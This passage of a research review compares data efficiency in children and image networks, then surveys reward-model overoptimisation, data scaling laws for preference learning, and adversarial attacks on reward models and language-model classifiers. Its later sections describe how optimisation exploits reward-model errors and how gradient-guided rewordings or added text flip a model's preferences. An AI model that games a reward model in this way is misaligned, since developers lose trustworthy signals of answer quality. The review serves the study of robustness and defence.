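Any such comparison depends on how one counts what a child has seen. Huber and colleagues used

images = waking seconds × fixations per second ÷ fixations per new image.

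A fixation is a pause of the eyes between jumps, when they take in most visual information. By their estimate, a five-year-old has been awake for 99.4 million seconds. Children of that age make about 2.56 fixations a second when they inspect pictures, which gives 254 million fixations. But a child who stares at a toy for a minute hasn't seen 150 different images in any useful sense, so the last term matters a great deal:

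| A new image counts every | Images by age five |
|---|---|
| fixation | 254 million |
| 3 fixations (about 1 second) | 85 million |
| 24 fixations (about 9 seconds) | 10.6 million |
| minute | 1.7 million |

Huber and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most reasonable. Their published minimum is 4.2 million because they divided the number of fixations by 60, which corresponds to a new image every 23 seconds, not every minute. The assumption about how often a new image occurs changes the total 150-fold. The other assumptions matter much less. The waking-time estimate implies 14.7 hours a day over the first five years, which seems high for small children, but using 12.5 hours would lower every total by only about 15%.

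The number of images a network has seen is also ambiguous. ResNeXt trained on 1.28 million photographs 90 times each, so it processed 115 million images. Networks and children presumably learn less from repeated images than from new ones.

The comparison with SWAG holds despite all this. SWAG processed 7.2 billion images to do about as well as 13- to 15-year-olds, who have made at most 779 million fixations. BiT-M was more accurate on distorted pictures than the youngest group, and its 14 million distinct images fall within the reasonable range for a five-year-old. Counting repeats raises its total to 420 million, more than a five-year-old's fixations. So children clearly need less data than the billion-image models, but whether they need less than the most efficient networks depends on how the images are counted.

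The trend with age is useful because it doesn't depend on how one counts a network's images. Between the youngest group and the adults, the number of fixations grew eightfold. Accuracy rose by 24 points on distorted pictures and by 23 points on undistorted ones, so most of the improvement was probably in knowing the objects and doing the task rather than in coping with distortion.

### Training networks on what people see

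A more direct test is to train a network on human-like input. In 2021, Emin Orhan estimated that standard methods would need between a million and a billion years of such input to recognise objects as well as people do. *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023) reached a very different conclusion. It increased network size and image resolution as well as the amount of data, while the earlier study had increased only the amount of data.

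Orhan collected 4,971 hours of long, continuous video, mostly from cameras worn on the head. About three-quarters came from a single collection of adults' daily activities, and about a tenth from three young children. He trained 78 networks on amounts ranging from half an hour to the whole collection. They learned without labels by filling in hidden parts of each frame. He then fine-tuned them on a few labelled pictures and fitted

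accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁)(a₂ log d + b₂)(a₃ log r + b₃),

where n is hours of video, d is the number of parameters and r is the number of pixels per image. Because the three terms multiply, a larger network or sharper images make extra video more valuable.

The table separates Orhan's best measured results from his projections. The ImageNet test allows five guesses, and Orhan takes 90% as a lower bound on human accuracy. The altered pictures come from the 2021 laboratory study, and people average 72.3% on them.

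| Test | Video | Parameters | Image width | Fewer labels | More labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, measured | 0.6 years | 0.6 billion | 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| ImageNet, projected | 2.3 years | 2.5 billion | 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |
| Altered pictures, measured | 0.6 years | 0.6 billion | 476 | 28.0% | 39.0% |
| Altered pictures, projected | 14.2 years | 15.8 billion | 2,380 | 45.0% | 70.6% |

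No network in the study came close to people on either test. Projected accuracy on altered pictures reaches roughly human level only with the larger set of labels, which includes about 26,000 ImageNet photographs. With just the 321 practice pictures that the human participants had, it reaches only 45%.

The formula also sets no upper limit on accuracy. On altered pictures, enlarging all three quantities fivefold raises accuracy from a measured 39.0% to a projected 52.7%, and another fivefold increase raises the projection to 70.6%. Two more such increases would take it past 100%. Orhan got broadly similar projections from two other formulas, but extrapolating 25-fold in three quantities at once still goes far beyond the data.

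Even if the 14.2-year estimate is right, the network would still be less efficient than a child. Orhan counts 24 hours a day, so 14.2 years is about 124,000 hours, while Huber and colleagues put a five-year-old's waking time at about 27,600 hours. For ordinary ImageNet pictures, the network is projected to need only about 20,000 hours. The study's best-supported finding is that Orhan's 2021 estimate depended heavily on using a small network and small images. When he kept both small again, the new experiments still gave estimates of 1 million to 100 million years.

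The learning method matters too. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, note that standard methods learn much less from video of what infants see than from curated collections such as ImageNet. Their network receives one video frame and a tenth of another, less than half a second away, and predicts the rest of the second frame. After training on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 children, it was competitive with specialised systems at tracking motion, judging depth and separating objects from their surroundings. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks. Aw and colleagues did not test whether the network recognises distorted objects, so their results show that it learns other visual skills efficiently but do not establish whether it is robust.

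### Starting with poor vision

Newborns see a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tried giving networks the same start. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and altered the training pictures to match each simulated age in three ways:

- **Acuity.** They blurred each picture. For one 224 pixels wide, their formula gives a blur of about 9 pixels at a newborn-like 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels at normal adult vision.
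- **Contrast.** They split each picture into coarse and fine patterns and deleted those too weak for someone of that age to see.
- **Colour.** They mixed each picture with a grey copy, using less grey as the simulated age increased.

The training sets were small, from 280,000 to 1.5 million images. On the largest, a standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an ordinary accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest version of the new training raised these to 70% and 65.0%. A middle version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost about four points of accuracy, and the strongest reached 90%, within the human range. Large models trained on far more data scored lower. (The networks went through their images 300 times, so even the smallest set meant 84 million presentations, about the same as the higher of the two reasonable estimates for a five-year-old.)

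Training on the altered pictures also helped with distortions. When noise, blur or bad weather effects were strong, the middle version was about twice as accurate as the standard network. As blur increased, its accuracy fell roughly as people's did.

The results are only weak evidence of robustness to attacks. Accuracy under the strongest PGD attack tested rose from 11% to 39%, but that attack could change each pixel by only 0.001 of the brightness range. This is about a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the attacked picture in an ordinary image file would round the change away. The standard comparison for CIFAR-10 allows changes more than 30 times as large. Lu and colleagues also count several kinds of random noise as attacks, and their network beat adversarially trained ones on these. However, random noise is not a worst-case input, and adversarial training worked well against the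 optimised attacks.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the order mattered by shuffling the simulated ages, so that the network still trained on images simulating poor vision but not in sequence. Its shape bias was noticeably lower than with the natural order, which is good evidence that order affects which cues a network uses. But the published comparison covers only shape and texture, so the gains on distorted pictures might come from training on degraded images in any order.

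Contrast mattered more than blur. A network trained with only the contrast changes had a shape bias of 73%, while one trained with only the blur reached 41%. Strong coarse patterns mostly carry an object's overall structure, and weak ones mostly carry texture, so deleting the weak ones makes a network rely more on shape.

Cai, Nunna and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, used a similar progression without labels. They began with blurred, greyish pictures and trained networks to give neighbouring video frames similar representations. One experiment used about 35,000 frames from one child's head camera. They report that training this way before standard training improved recognition more than standard training alone, including on kinds of picture outside the training data. Here too, the benefit could come partly from the blur itself or from the use of neighbouring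 frames.

### Training on degraded pictures

Researchers trained networks on blurred pictures before anyone simulated the rest of infant vision. Lu and colleagues cite several studies, including 2024 work by Hojin Jang and Frank Tong, in which blur made networks more robust but left their shape bias far from human. Blurring the test pictures instead brings CLIP's mistakes closer to people's without changing the network.

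In May 2026, Parde, Zhao and Tong, in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, showed people pictures that started out extremely blurred or noisy and gradually became clearer, and recorded the threshold at which people recognised the object. They then found the equivalent thresholds for two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, trained on blur, on noise, or on artificial snow, fog and rain. Blur training helped with both blur and noise. Noise training helped a lot with noise and a little with blur. Training on any of these degradations brought the networks' thresholds closer to people's.

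This is more encouraging than the 2018 experiments, in which training on one kind of noise left a network close to chance on another. The severity of the degradation may partly explain the difference. Parde and colleagues found that weather effects and mild noise helped much less than strong noise, and they suggest that strong degradation forces a network to learn more robust features. That would also fit the infant studies, where the early pictures are very poor. But a few kinds of strongly degraded picture are still a narrow test of whether a network can cope with unanticipated distortions.

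### What else a child brings

These experiments are good evidence that the right kind of visual experience can replace some of the quantity. Networks trained on about a million suitably degraded pictures rely on shape more than networks trained on a thousand times as many ordinary ones, and they handle distortions much better than standard networks trained on the same pictures. It is less clear that children become robust this way, because they differ from networks in several other ways.

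Evolution may have given the brain a head start that a count of fixations would leave out. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026) found that brain activity in two-month-olds already distinguishes categories of object. At 11.5 waking hours a day, a two-month-old has been awake for about 2.5 million seconds, which may be enough for some learning, so the finding does not show that the categories are innate. Huber and colleagues could not separate innate ability from early learning either, because their youngest participants were four years old.

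Children also choose what to look at. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (Yu, Aubret and colleagues, 2026) used existing head-camera and eye-tracking recordings of 38 toddlers playing with 24 toys to train networks on the small area around each toddler's gaze. The networks recognised the toys 86.3% of the time, compared with 83.8% when trained on areas from the centre of the camera's view and 73.6% when trained on areas chosen at random. Most of the advantage over random viewing therefore came from where the toddlers pointed their heads, and eye movements added a little more. Training on the camera's whole view gave 78.4%, so leaving out the surroundings also helped. The tests used the same toys without distortions, but they show that some images are more useful for training than others, which counting images doesn't capture.

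Touch may help too. Huber and colleagues cite a study in which networks trained on sight and simulated touch were less sensitive to an object's viewpoint than networks trained on sight alone. They also suggest that children may create extra training data by recombining remembered scenes in imagination and dreams. If so, children might rely on large amounts of data, much as the best CIFAR-10 classifiers rely on generated images, and counting only what reaches children's eyes would leave out most of that data.

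## Data size and robustness in language models and reward models

Researchers have to search deliberately for an image classifier's failures, but language model developers run a similar search as a normal part of training. They want the model to give answers that people prefer, but people can't judge millions of answers. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict human judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training encourages good answers, but it also encourages answers that the reward model overrates.

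A reward model is usually a language model with a changed final layer, so that it returns a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the preferred one. The standard method treats

1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

as the probability that the first answer wins, and adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. A lead of 2 therefore means an 88% chance of winning.

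### Scores that rise and then fall

Because asking people to check every highly scored answer would be expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

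The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Gao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to raise the proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation.

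One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. (Single prompts don't follow a smooth curve. From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about potholes that the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.)

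Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by its KL divergence, which is how far the optimised choice of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Writing d for its square root, they fitted these curves to the change in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where its height is α²/4β. As a made-up example, let α be 1 and β be 0.2:

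| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Halving β would double the peak to 2.5, but reaching it would take about 200 billion answers. With 100 answers, the score would rise only from 1.18 to 1.54. A better proxy therefore helps most when optimisation is heavy.

The best-of-n formula has good support. Gao and colleagues chose it using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

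### What more comparisons changed

For a proxy reward model of fixed size, training on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance, and larger ones did not need noticeably less data to do better.

Repeating the same comparisons barely helped. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, where guessing would give 0.693. Four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

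Gao and colleagues found that α and β changed smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, but they found no trend as clear when the number of training comparisons grew. They also found weak evidence that proxies with the same ordinary test loss hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. An image classifier, by contrast, can have excellent ordinary accuracy and no robust accuracy.

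One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-n only selects among answers the language model would write anyway. With 60,000 answers, it will usually miss failures much rarer than one in 60,000. An image attack, by contrast, can construct inputs that random sampling would almost never produce.

### A law for the number of comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed the missing law for data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score. This peak grew roughly as

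a + b√(log M).

Growth of this kind is very slow. By the formula, if going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by a certain amount, raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

The formula comes from a simple model in which the true scores of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each comparison then gives information only about its two answers, so M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. The best of 2M random draws is about σ√(2 log 2M) above average, so no method can gain more than that from the data. The gain also can't exceed σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence. Once K reaches roughly log M, further optimisation can add little.

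The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula, √(log M). For the smallest proxies, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, and log M explained 99.0%. Statistical tests did favour √(log M) for the larger proxies. The trend also persisted when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

The explanation is less certain. The theory assumes that a comparison only helps score the answers being compared, but the real proxies had to score answers to 128 new prompts. The theory also assumes an ideal proxy whose scores for the answers it selects are right on average, so it explains why the gold score stops rising but not why it falls.

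The experiment doesn't separate size from variety either. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The measured growth could come largely from the extra prompts.

### Better sources and better labels

Public forums supply far more comparisons than paid annotators because their users vote on answers. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 comparisons from each of three forums. On RM-Bench, a test that includes factual errors, code, mathematics and safety, the model scored 72.5% with comparisons from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, 60.7% with Reddit and 60.9% with Quora. Training on StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 75.0%, and scores on general human preferences were about the same as with the whole site. As with web images, the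 results depended heavily on the source of the data, and a wider range of topics added little.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that a reward model's performance depends on how well its training data covers the test. It describes reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. Models trained on two datasets with fairly clear preferences did worse on the chosen test than those trained on a third, because the comparisons in the two datasets were less connected to those in the test.

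Wang and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs. The effect of more data depended on the test:

- On answers with deliberate flaws, such as factual errors or irrelevant content, the loss fell steadily for models of every size.
- On questions with definite answers, the largest model improved throughout, but the smallest failed to generalise on any of the six tests.
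- On people's or GPT-4's general preferences, more data brought no steady improvement and sometimes made the loss worse.

Wang and colleagues call the tests that use deliberately flawed answers "adversarial" and suggest that reward models' exploitable weaknesses may come from too little data. The tests are weak evidence for this explanation because their makers wrote the flawed answers in advance and did not search for answers that fooled these particular models.

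More data did reduce the model's reliance on answer length as a shortcut. Early in training, the model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. As training continued, accuracy stayed about the same when the longer answer was preferred and kept rising when the shorter one was. The model evidently learned first that the longer answer is usually preferred, and needed many more examples to learn the exceptions.

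When Wang and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter model to choose the best of 256 answers, the benefit of more training data depended on which judge scored the chosen answers. On one benchmark, the chosen answers improved until the model had trained on about 10 million pairs. On another, whose judge tends to favour long answers, they were best after 600,000 pairs.

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs from public datasets and selected 26 million of them. People checked a small part of the data, and language models used those judgements as examples when checking the rest. Checking mattered more than quantity. In an early version, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting model, while about 290,000 checked pairs let an 8-billion-parameter model beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a smaller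 comparison, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points.

The finished models also depended less on style. RM-Bench has an easy version in which style favours the better answer and a hard version in which it favours the worse one.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork's earlier model, 8 billion parameters | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
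| Previous best open model, 70 billion | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion, built on Qwen3 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion, built on Llama 3.1 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

Skywork's earlier model and the model in the last row both started from Llama 3.1, so most of the 37-point gain on the hard version probably comes from the new training data. But the starting model matters nearly as much, since the last three models trained on the same 26 million pairs and their scores differ by up to 32 points. Liu and colleagues drew the pairs from more than 40 public sources, some of which may resemble the benchmarks, as web images resemble the sketch tests.

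### Rewording the answers

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether leading reward models keep their preferences when the wording or format changes but the better answer stays the same. They applied 28 kinds of change, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra punctuation. In the original mathematics questions, the right answer always appeared in one format and the wrong answer in another. Swapping the formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Large and small models lost similar amounts of accuracy across the benchmark.

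They then trained three versions of a new reward model. The first used only the original answers. The second added paraphrases as ordinary extra data, and the third used the same paraphrases but penalised any difference between an answer's score and its paraphrase's score. The table shows how many points of accuracy each version lost when the test answers changed.

| Training | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
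|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers only | 15.3 | 16.6 | 9.2 | 20.7 |
| Paraphrases as extra data | 12.2 | 12.9 | 7.2 | 18.2 |
| Penalty for different scores | 7.9 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 15.8 |

The penalty helped more than the extra data, and it also helped with changes quite unlike paraphrasing. However, it lowered accuracy on unaltered answers in ordinary chat from 93.6% to 90.5%. Still, when Wu and colleagues used the reward models to choose among 64 answers, an AI judge preferred the answers chosen with the model trained with the penalty.

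Unlike these changes, the attack in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) targets a particular reward model. It uses the model's gradients to find the words that most influence its preference, then has GPT-4o reword them until the preference reverses. This is much closer to an adversarial attack on images, and it can make a reward model prefer the worse answer without any obvious change in meaning.

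Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, also searched for small edits that make a rejected answer outscore the preferred one. Each search could test 256 edited versions per step for up to 512 steps. A reward model that does well on a fixed test such as RM-Bench may still be vulnerable to such a search.

Tamber and colleagues found that training reward models on altered answers made them harder to fool. Training against one kind of change often failed to protect against others, but training against a combination gave broader protection. Language models trained with the resulting reward models exploited reward errors less. The researchers also found that a reward model can look more robust than it is if the search for answers that fool it is weak, a familiar problem when testing defences for image models.

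### Language models under attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied how well language models resist attack. They turned models from two families into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, then searched for short text additions that changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The Pythia models ranged from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text, so differences between them reflect size and not data.

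Without adversarial training, larger models were often but not always more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task about word lengths, size made no difference.

Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the models on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

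Attackers can also use more computation. On the spam task, if the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, an attacker could keep a 2% success rate without doubling its own. At any fixed model size, the attacker therefore gained when both sides doubled their computation. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues, though this is a long extrapolation from a few simple tasks.

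The protection also depended on where the attack text appeared. Howe and colleagues trained the models on attacks that added text at the end of a prompt. When the text was added near the end instead, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. No model reliably resisted text added at the beginning.

Studies of milder changes find a steadier benefit from size. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested models on prompts whose words were randomly split into unusual pieces. The relative accuracy loss fell from 14.65% to 10.84% as model size increased. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports that higher-capacity models tolerate more corrupted examples in their prompts, with some exceptions. Part of that trend may just reflect ability, since models that did poorly with clean examples had almost no tolerance to measure.

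### How far the comparison with images goes

Some of the patterns in language models and reward models match those in image models. More data of the right kind improves results on fixed tests, and the source of the data matters as well as the amount. Training on attacked examples helps much more reliably than size alone against attacks that search for a model's failures. Each further gain takes far more data than the last, as in the scaling law for adversarially trained image models.

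But no text study is a good equivalent of training an ordinary CLIP model on ever more data and then attacking it at a fixed budget. Howe and colleagues varied model size and the amount of adversarial training, but not the amount of ordinary text. The large preference studies varied the data but mostly used fixed tests. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues varied the data under optimisation, but they limited how far the overall distribution of answers could shift, not how much any single answer could change.

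Text also has no natural equivalent of brightening a pixel by 1/255 of its range, because words are discrete. Adding "not" may reverse an answer's meaning, even though it changes far less text than rewriting every sentence, which may preserve the meaning. Researchers therefore limit attacks in different ways, such as capping the number of edits or requiring the meaning to stay the same, which makes their results hard to compare.

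One test in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* adds a warning to the better answer, saying that it may be harmful or misleading. If the reward model then prefers the other answer, the test counts this as an error. But a careful reader might also trust an answer less with that warning, so the change in preference may not always be a mistake.

These studies don't compare the robustness of reward models with that of people. In the gold-model experiments, the standard is another reward model, which may share some of the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues also point out that people sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Researchers have begun to optimise images to mislead both people and models under the same limits, but none of these studies did this with answers, so they can't show how close any reward model is to human robustness.
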